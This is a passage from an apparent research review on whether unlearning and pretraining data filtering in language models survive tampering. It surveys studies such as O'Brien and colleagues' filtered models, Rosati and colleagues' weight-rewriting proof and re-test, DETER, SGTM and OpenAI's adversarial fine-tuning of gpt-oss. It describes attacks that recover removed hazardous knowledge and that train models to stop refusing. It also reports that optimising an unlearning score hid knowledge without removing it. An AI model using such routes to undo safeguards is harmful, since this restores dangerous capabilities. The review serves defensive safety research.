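If the knowledge is still inside a model, a developer might be able to predict how easily it will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 398 public models that had been made to unlearn invented authors using one of eight methods. To calculate a score called J-Access, the researchers translated activations in the middle and later layers into words, then counted how often a forgotten name was among the ten most likely words when the model didn't output it. The score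 is 0 for a model never trained on the invented authors and 1 for the original model before unlearning.

The median score was 0.69, so most models had kept much of their internal access to the names. The researchers then fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The score correlated more weakly with how many answers returned, at 0.35. That correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual tests of forgetting, where a forecast would be most useful.

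J-Access could not predict which individual facts would return. Its accuracy was 0.504, and guessing scores 0.5. Song and colleagues think this is because unlearning blocks a retrieval path that the facts share, so the state of the path matters more than the trace of any one fact. That is plausible, but the result could also mean that J-Access is too crude to detect such traces.

Training a model to lower its J-Access score hid the names from the test without removing them. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that an attack revived rose from 28% to 39%.

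*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) scores unlearning by copying an unlearned model's activations into the original model. If the original can still produce the forgotten answer from them, the knowledge has survived. The score runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for knowledge as absent as in a retrained model. RMU models that scored 0.99 recovered nothing under attack, while those that scored 0.17 recovered 70% of the answers. However, the test used invented facts, which can be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

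### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The accounts based on shared representations and dominant components are nearly the same explanation. The syntax result fits both, because many sentences share the same stock phrases. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) extends the idea beyond language models to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Its method chooses each edit to limit the overlap between forgotten and retained facts, and the paper compares the result with a retrained model that receives the same fine-tuning.

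Syntax alone can't explain all the cases. For example, the school mathematics problems that revived an RMU model's biology score are worded nothing like virology papers.

In the retrieval account, unlearning lowers a fact's coefficients, so the positive contributions to the answer should shrink. In the suppression account, it creates suppressing neurons, so those contributions should remain while negative ones grow. Both may happen, depending on the unlearning method. In either case the knowledge stays in the weights, and the change may affect parts of the model that many facts share.

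The sharpest conflict is between distance and selectivity. The distance account implies that large changes to the model, even random ones, help unlearning last, while CIR's developers say that unlearning lasts only if it barely disturbs the rest of the model. Weight Distortion disturbs the whole model and still resists recovery in image classifiers. This may be because it repairs the damage by training on the retain set before release, so an attacker who trains on the same images has little left to repair. For language models, evidence from Chen and colleagues supports selectivity.

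A model can resist recovering forgotten material and still learn new tasks. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage to RMU, which lowered recovery on WMDP under both harmful and benign fine-tuning. The resulting model also learned to classify news stories better than the plain RMU model did.

### Tests by other teams

CIR has the best outside support. The MCU paper tested CIR and found that it worked well with a loss that disrupts the outputs of MLP blocks. The paper was promoting its own addition to CIR, so its researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate CIR's benefits. CIR lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score after an attack from 58.8% to 29.7%, with an MMLU score within half a point of the original model's. On WMDP-Cyber, it lowered the score after the attack from 55.8% to 37.2%.

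CIR was much less effective with RMU's loss, leaving scores of 47.6% on biology and 50.5% on cybersecurity after the attack, so its success depends on the loss it is combined with. The re-test used the same selection of questions and the same kind of attack as the original paper, so it doesn't show how CIR would fare against a very different attacker.

There seems to be no independent test of MUDMAN. The results above for RepSelect, MCU, SSIUU and rephrasing the forget set all come from the teams that proposed those methods. Chen and colleagues tested distance as a predictor, but they did not test Weight Distortion. Their noisy models collapsed, but this is not evidence against Weight Distortion because those models had no repair stage.

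Even if CIR withstands stronger attacks, it has so far removed only a few hundred facts. Its developers expect that protecting a model against biological and cyber misuse would require removing orders of magnitude more. They also found that existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly harmless material, so experts would have to write better ones and keep them secret.

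## Filtering hazardous text out of the training data

The defences covered so far alter a model that has already learned hazardous material. Data filtering removes that material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with circuit breaking. Rosati and colleagues challenged this result in October 2026. They proved that a model's lack of information can't by itself guarantee that it will relearn slowly. In a short re-test, they also got a filtered model to learn its training questions about as well as an unfiltered one.

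### A keyword list and a classifier

Training data has to be filtered before a model is trained, so O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Pretraining used about 500 billion tokens from 410 million web documents. A final phase, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. One complete run took about five days on 128 graphics processors.

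The filter starts with a list of 6,178 keywords. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model, to search about 15,000 papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set for scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. They then used Llama to reassess each term separately, and dropped terms that occurred mostly in harmless biology papers. The list still includes words as general as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics". The filter flags any document that contains two or more of the keywords.

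A classifier can then review the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled examples of hazardous and harmless text. The classifier estimates the probability that each part of a document is hazardous, and a document passes only if the estimate for every part is below about 1%.

Building both steps and running them on all the training data took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model. That share should shrink for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends mainly on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also grows with the number of weights.

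The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents twice to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model.

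Much of what the strong filter removed must have been harmless. On a set of labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. When the researchers used the classifier throughout and raised its threshold to 50%, the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. They chose to remove too much rather than too little. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes a more precise approach, filtering single tokens instead of whole documents.

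### Scores before any tampering

EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the project, published scores for most of the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two biology tests are the stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, with 868 and 1,076 questions. Random guessing would score 25% on either test. The "light filter" is the version that removed 0.94% of pretraining documents.

| Model | Biology, four options | Biology, answers scored separately | MMLU |
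|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Light filter | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 39.5 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.8 | 24.0 | 42.1 |

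On these untouched models, filtering has no clear advantage over circuit breaking. The strong filter reduces accuracy to chance when the program scores each answer separately, but the model still scores ten points above chance when it can compare four options. Circuit breaking with LAT does as well as the strong filter on one test and better on the other, and a developer can add it to a finished model.

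The light filter achieved about 60% of the strong filter's effect on both tests while removing roughly a ninth as many pretraining documents. Most of the relevant knowledge therefore seems to come from a small part of the data, which is encouraging for more precise filtering, although the rest of the effect required removing far more text.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice practice, after screening those documents with the same keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the four-option biology test, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them.

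Filtering had little effect on general ability. The average over four general tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which has little to do with biology. Differences of a point or two between these averages probably mean little.

A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model scored only 18 points above guessing on one biology test and 11 on the other, so there was little knowledge for the filters to keep out. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 64.6% and 46.3%. The few documents in every hundred that a filter misses might matter more for a model that learns more from each one.

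### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text for thousands of steps, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. This fits the explanation that fine-tuning on harmless text restores a model's access to knowledge it already has. A circuit-broken model trained on unfiltered data still has the biology in its weights, while a filtered model has much less to recover.

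In the adversarial attack, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach each model the biology directly by training it on the whole WMDP-Bio forget set. Training took two passes through the set, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The set's 24,453 papers include those that the test questions were based on, so the attacker had unusually suitable material. The researchers ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA. Mixing in harmless text did not help the attack.

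O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models with the best defences added after training. They published the results as curves instead of exact accuracies. They compared filtering with circuit breaking but not with TAR, which they considered too expensive and unreliable.

The attack used ten times as many steps as the longest that Qi and colleagues had run against TAR, but only two and a half times as many examples. Theirs ran for up to 1,000 steps with at most 64 examples in each, or 64,000 in all. This one ran for 10,000 steps with 16 passages in each, or 160,000 in all.

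Even this attack takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to have more trouble getting suitable text, because a good collection of hazardous material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. But nobody knows how good the collection would have to be, and the cost would fall if a smaller or rougher one were enough.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work for biology partly because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Filtering for general harmfulness has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Maini et al. and Li et al., in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack with prompts, even after safety training.

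They tested this with two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight models, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also much easier than the ordinary one to manipulate with examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs exact facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or agree to a bad request. A few examples are enough to show a model how to agree, but it still needs a source for the details of a technique. The explanation is sensible, though the evidence comes from comparisons across different models, filters and tests. If it's right, a developer could use filtering to limit what a model knows about weapons but would need another method to make it refuse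 harmful requests.

### Teaching false facts

Replacing hazardous facts with false ones might slow an attacker more than just leaving them out, because the model would have to unlearn the errors before it could learn the truth. Anthropic had reported encouraging results from changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, so O'Brien and colleagues tried the idea on a larger scale.

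The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP-Bio forget set in two ways. The subtler version kept basic biology intact but replaced advanced terms, numbers and names with wrong ones that a non-expert would not notice. In a sample from the instructions, the anthrax bacterium was "cone-shaped". The cruder version kept the subject of each paragraph and filled the rest with misplaced school biology. In its sample, the same bacterium was a "mitochondrial virus". The researchers mixed these documents into the annealing data of models with the strong filter.

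The false facts mostly didn't help. On four-option multiple-choice tests, the models learned slightly more slowly under adversarial fine-tuning than models with filtering alone, but on other tests they were no more resistant, and sometimes less. The documents containing the false facts often raised the biology scores they were supposed to lower.

If Claude followed its instructions, the models can't have learned the correct answers from the false documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them exploit patterns in the answer options. They also point out that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so different documents might give the same protein different false functions, and the model would never encounter a consistent false claim. The experiment is therefore evidence against this way of producing false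 documents, but weaker evidence about a carefully planned set in which the errors agree.

### Filtering with circuit breaking

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model worked better. It lowered the strongly filtered model's score on the four-option test from 35.4% to 25.0%, the level of guessing. The combined models also resisted attacks on their activations better than models with either defence alone. In the open-book test, they could not use hazardous text in their prompts until fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking.

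Without LAT, the combination damaged general ability more than either defence did alone. The MMLU score fell to 39.5%, and the score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 55.8% to 48.0%. Including LAT looks like the better trade-off, because the everyday reasoning score returned to normal and MMLU recovered to 42.1%, with a biology score of 27.8%.

The gain against fine-tuning was slight at best, as one would expect given how quickly fine-tuning disables circuit breaking.

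### Equal outputs, unequal learning speeds

When EleutherAI released the models, it invited others to look for situations in which filtering is less resistant than its experiments suggested. Rosati and colleagues did so without changing the models' outputs.

Take a model with only two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b. The attacker wants an output of 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

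L = ½(ab − 1)²

The weights (1, 0.1) and (10, 0.01) both give an output of 0.1, so no test of the outputs could tell the two models apart. But fine-tuning follows the slopes of the loss, which are (ab − 1)·b for a and (ab − 1)·a for b. The slopes depend on the individual weights as well as their product. One step of size 0.01 gives:

| Starting weights | Slopes for a and b | New weights | New output |
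|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | −0.09 and −0.9 | (1.0009, 0.109) | about 0.109 |
| (10, 0.01) | −0.009 and −9 | (10.00009, 0.1) | about 1.0 |

One model has barely started to learn, and the other has finished. The large value of a makes the slope for b ten times steeper and then multiplies the resulting change in b by ten times as much, so the change in output is about 100 times larger.

Rosati and colleagues state this for any number of weights. Suppose that multiplying the weights θ by a matrix A never changes the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning that starts from Aθ then has the same effect as fine-tuning that starts from θ with the update

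θ ← θ − η·P·∇L(θ), where P = A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ.

In the example, A multiplies a by 10 and divides b by 10. P therefore divides the step size for a by 100 and multiplies the step size for b by 100. Rewriting the model amounts to choosing a new step size for each weight. Language models also have equivalent versions of this kind, and an attacker can switch between them without training or data.

Suppose a developer argues that a filtered model is safe to release because its weights contain no information about the hazardous documents, so an attacker will need at least B steps. All equivalent versions of the model contain the same information, so this bound must hold for all of them. B therefore can't be larger than the number of steps an attacker needs for the fastest version.

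The fastest version might still be slow, so the proof also needs an example in which it is fast. Let the input x be either 1 or −1, let the right answer be x itself, and let the output be a·x. A model that has never trained on this task has a = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1. A single training step of size 1 takes a to 1, which makes every answer right. Missing information alone therefore cannot guarantee, in general, that learning a task will take more than one step.

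The case is extreme because the input already is the answer and the model only has to pass it on, which is not true of real virology. But a filtered model still keeps a good deal of ordinary biology that an attacker can build on.

Slow relearning doesn't show that information is missing, either. In another of their constructions, a model with one weight trains on a single harmful example, whose answer is 1 or −1, and then on harmless examples whose answer is 0. With a step size of 0.5, the harmful example moves the weight from 0 to 0.5 or −0.5, and each harmless example halves it. After three harmless examples, the weight is 0.0625 or −0.0625. Its sign still reveals whether the harmful answer was 1 or −1, but fine-tuning must move the weight further to reach that answer than it would have right after the harmful example.

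The proof by Rosati and colleagues rules out a guarantee based on information alone, but they accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow real attacks. The formula for P applies to plain gradient descent, and other ways of updating the weights would need their own analysis.

### The re-test

They then attacked O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter by fine-tuning all the weights on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions with their answers. They kept the other 100 questions for testing. They ran the attack three times, with the questions in a different order each time, and each run had 293 steps of four questions. They also attacked a rewritten version of each model whose outputs matched the original's.

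| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Strong filter, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Strong filter, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the earlier results are "simply artifacts" of the form in which the weights happened to be stored, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

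The biggest gap in the experiment is that it sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. An attacker can rewrite either, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. If the same kind of rewriting also makes the unfiltered model learn faster, filtering may keep its advantage. All four versions also used the same step size. Rewriting a model amounts to changing its step sizes, so a larger step size alone might have produced some of the filtered model's improvement.

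On the held-out questions, the filtered model remained six points behind, at 54.0% against 60.0%. These scores matter more, because a model can memorise its training questions without understanding them. However, there were only 100 held-out questions, so chance alone makes each score uncertain by about five points, and the gap might disappear in a larger test.

The held-out score of 54.0% is also weak evidence of biological knowledge. The test used the full WMDP-Bio set, on which three models had scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options. Training on more than a thousand practice questions could easily teach a model the patterns in those options. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific papers and used stricter tests, so the two experiments measured rather different things.

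The re-test was also much shorter, with 1,172 short questions against 160,000 passages in the original attack. It shows that rewriting can remove most of the difference between the models early in training. Its 293 steps are too few to show whether a filtered model would fall behind later, when the attack has to supply facts that the unfiltered model has already been trained on, or would learn even faster than O'Brien and colleagues found.

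The slowed-down unfiltered model is better evidence for the challenge. No one had removed any biology from it, and its outputs at release were unchanged. Yet it took longer than the filtered model to reach 60% in training and ended slightly lower on the held-out questions. An evaluator who looked only at the speed of recovery would have concluded that it had less knowledge of biology than the filtered model. Rewriting is no real defence, since an attacker could easily reverse it, but it shows that slow learning can have causes other than missing knowledge.

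The same problem affects tests of unlearning. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small model to forget two categories of news story. The model took 280 steps to recover them as released, but only 25 after its weights were rewritten in an equivalent form. This was a single run on a model far smaller than any that people use for chat, but the rewriting made recovery more than eleven times faster. Rosati and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the form of the weights they attacked, the update rule and the amount of tuning, and judge a model's resistance by the fastest recovery from any version an attacker could reach.

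*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), published a month after this challenge, still calls filtering a "substantially more durable alternative" to unlearning after training, and its main text does not address the challenge. Researchers could measure how much of filtering's advantage remains by speeding up both models and then training them on papers for thousands of steps.

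## Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

DETER, a method from Glarou and Jaggi, uses some of the hazardous documents that a developer has filtered out of the training data. It trains the model to predict them badly while the model learns everything else. In a model with 1.03 billion weights, restoring the missing knowledge took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did with filtering alone. But the attack still needed only about two million tokens, or 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

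Models of this size contain too little knowledge for a test about weapons to be informative. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used medicine as a harmless stand-in, and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted the models to retain.

### One reversed step in every fifty

Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to rank a large collection of educational web pages by how medical they were. They removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up a fifth of the text. In a test sample, this caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. They used the highest-ranked of these pages, which made up 5% of the original text, as the forget set.

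Most steps are the usual pretraining update on the remaining text D:

θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ; D)

Every 50 steps, DETER adds one step that raises the loss on the forget set F:

θ ← θ + c·η·∇L(θ; F)

The number c makes the reversed step larger than an ordinary one. It was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. (The experiments used an optimiser that reshapes the slopes before applying them, but the principle is the same.)

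Suppose η is 0.01, c is 5, and a weight of 2.0 has a slope of 0.6 on medical text. The reversed step raises the weight to 2.03. If the weight also affects predictions on general text, the next 50 ordinary steps can move it back to a value that works for general text. Those steps hardly move a weight that affects only medical text, so the change survives. Pretraining can therefore repair most of the damage to general ability as it occurs.

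This may be why such a crude method works here. The reversed step is gradient ascent, which often ruins a finished model. When Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a finished, filtered model with 521 million weights, recovery took only 1.06 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. Spreading the same kind of step through pretraining raised the figure to 13.5 times. On their smallest model, they also tried six more elaborate losses, including one that pushes predictions towards uniform guessing. None gave a better balance between resistance and general damage.

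Optimisers keep running averages of past slopes, and DETER keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step. When both kinds shared one set of averages in the smallest model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. Medicine also looked much more thoroughly suppressed, but nearly all of the extra suppression vanished within the first few steps of an attack.

### The cost of recovery

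Glarou and Jaggi attacked the models by fine-tuning them on medical papers from PubMed until they matched a model pretrained on unfiltered data at predicting unseen papers. For each model, they used the learning rate that worked fastest. The table shows how many million tokens this took. The last column divides DETER's figure by the number of pretraining tokens, which was about 20 per weight.

| Weights | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER, share of pretraining |
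|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 0.010% |

The attack that undoes DETER uses 2.09 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20.6 billion that the largest model was pretrained on. At 40,960 tokens per step, it takes 51 steps. That is a large, twentyfold gain over filtering alone, but filtering alone is undone in only two or three steps. O'Brien and colleagues used about 150 times as many tokens to attack their filtered models. If computation grows in proportion to tokens and weights, their hardware figures imply that one graphics processor could undo DETER in a couple of minutes.

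DETER's advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, but part of that growth came from filtering becoming slightly easier to undo. The tokens needed to undo DETER rose about fivefold while the pretraining data grew ninefold, so they did not rise as a share of pretraining. If the share stayed at 0.01% for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, an attacker would need about a billion tokens, which would be a more serious obstacle. But this extrapolates by a factor of 500 from four models, each trained once, and the largest had a different setting of c.

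### Predicting medical papers and answering medical questions

All the models had learned from web pages, so the first batches of PubMed papers teach them how such papers are written as well as medicine. A model can therefore match the unfiltered model on PubMed text without knowing as much medicine.

The results on medical questions suggest that this effect is large. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers and compared it with the unfiltered model's. Before the attack, the loss of the filtered model with 521 million weights was 1.37 higher. Once the attack had brought that model level with the unfiltered one on PubMed text, the gap was 1.54, so its answers had not improved. The DETER model's gap fell from 5.33 to 2.32. For both methods, an attacker would therefore probably need more tokens than the table shows to restore useful medical knowledge.

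Those figures also show that a DETER model predicts medical text far worse than a model that had just never read about medicine would. At 1.03 billion weights, its loss on PubMed text before the attack was 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for filtering. A gap of 8.04 means that the right token typically gets about a three-thousandth of the probability the unfiltered model gives it. Some of the attacker's tokens must therefore go into undoing the suppression. The size of the initial loss can't fully explain how many tokens the attack needs, though, since RMU raised the loss by 4.05 and an attack removed that increase almost immediately.

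Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens. The DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, but no longer worse than the one with token filtering. On PubMed text, the attack had needed nine times as many tokens against DETER as against token filtering, but the difference may be much smaller for an attacker who wants answers to questions.

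### Biology and general skills

Most of the damage from DETER was to medical knowledge. For the largest model, DETER raised the loss by 0.01 on general web text and by 0.16 on answers to general questions, compared with no filtering. It raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, so each token of a correct answer typically had a little over half the probability it had without filtering. Filtering alone raised the biology loss by 0.44, which accounts for most of that increase. Token filtering and RMU raised it by 1.01 and 1.13.

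DETER did more damage to smaller models. In a model with 113 million weights, it raised the biology loss by 1.01, twice as much as filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models take longer to develop separate representations of medicine and biology, so early reversed steps damage both.

Starting the reversed steps later, 60% of the way through pretraining, raised the number of recovery tokens needed for the model with 521 million weights from 13.5 to 16 times that for filtering, but the increase in its biology loss also grew, from 0.70 to 1.02. Either way, the method adds only about 2% to pretraining computation, though keeping the second set of running averages takes roughly a third to a half more memory.

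### Removing single tokens

The token filtering in the table comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. If a travel article contains one paragraph on treating malaria, a token filter can drop that paragraph and keep the rest, while a document filter must keep or discard the whole article.

Rathi and Radford suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the training program leaves them out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either. To decide which tokens were medical, Rathi and Radford labelled examples using the internal features of a larger model, then trained a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token.

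The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. These factors describe how little medicine the models learned in pretraining, and an attacker does not need 7,000 times as much computation to teach them the rest.

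The gaps were much smaller under fine-tuning on PubMed papers. At 1.8 billion weights, recovery took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Token removal was therefore almost nine times as resistant as document filtering, whereas Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of only about two. Their document filter was much stricter, which probably explains some of the difference. They also applied RMU to a model that was already filtered, which would explain why RMU was more resistant than filtering in their results but less resistant in Rathi and Radford's.

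Token filtering unexpectedly helps when a developer later trains the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

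The method depends on accurate labels. Randomly flipping even a small share of them made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Filtering requires a developer to label the whole training set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's next-token probabilities. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its outputs contain little about that subject for the student to copy, even if the teacher's weights still hold the knowledge.

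Their first experiment shows why the student must start from random weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to copy the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as the English-only model. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the English-only model. The results were similar for arithmetic, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division.

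A developer has no such ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues used models that had unlearned Korean or multiplication by ordinary methods, including RMU. Fresh students distilled from these teachers relearned much more slowly than the teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. But a student can only be as good as its teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and distillation helped less.

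Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, but used 60–80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

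The result on hazardous knowledge was weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, with α at 0.25. The model relearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame a lack of training, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but the method's best results are still confined to Korean and arithmetic. UNDO would suit developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, because they would only have to add the unlearning.

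### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous material, but only in weights that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Training followed three rules:

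- Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved weights.
- A sample of other articles passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so that it learns to work without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The third rule matters because labelling always misses some biology text. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to update them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the language to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the finished model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million. If a data filter had missed the same tokens, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

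In the Wikipedia test, an attacker had to train the SGTM model on 92 million biology tokens before it matched an unfiltered model on biology. The attacker needed the same number against a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, 85 million against a filter for biology alone, and 13 million against RMU. SGTM preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. On general subjects, the SGTM model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation.

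The 92 million tokens are about 2.5% of the model's pretraining data, or 250 times DETER's share. This difference doesn't show that SGTM is the stronger defence, because plain filtering also looked far stronger in this test than in Glarou and Jaggi's. Here the unfiltered model had already been trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, and the attacker had to match it on the same kind of article. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, which used PubMed papers, the attacker had to match a model trained mostly on web pages. Glarou and Jaggi did not test SGTM, so nobody has compared SGTM and DETER under the same attack.

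Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds small removable modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A company could switch modules on for approved users. Without them, it would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects. In models with up to five billion weights, GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did. The fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge.

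These methods all have to be in place from the start of pretraining. REX, introduced in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), instead works on finished mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many interchangeable blocks (experts) and sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text while the old ones train on general text, deletes the new experts, and then applies a light round of RMU. This lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, from 83.2% to 32.4%, and its MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%.

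After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX model scored 42.8% on WMDP-Bio, while the score of a model with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But Jin and colleagues kept REX's extra experts in place during the fine-tuning and removed them only afterwards, along with whatever hazardous knowledge those experts had absorbed. Someone who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without them. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can keep training a model without bringing the knowledge back, but it doesn't test tamper resistance.

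Another reason for caution is that RMU produced part of the result. On a second model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the round of RMU then lowered it to 29.6%.

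## How a developer judged an open-weight release, the case of gpt-oss

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo most of the defences described so far. A developer who wants to publish them anyway can estimate how dangerous the model would be after an attack, and release it only if that danger seems acceptable. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with about 117 billion weights. The company trained copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology and hacking. It released the original after concluding that even the altered copies stayed below its danger threshold and added little to what other open models could do.

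### What OpenAI filtered

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data. It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material that it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), describes the fine-tuning tests and adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

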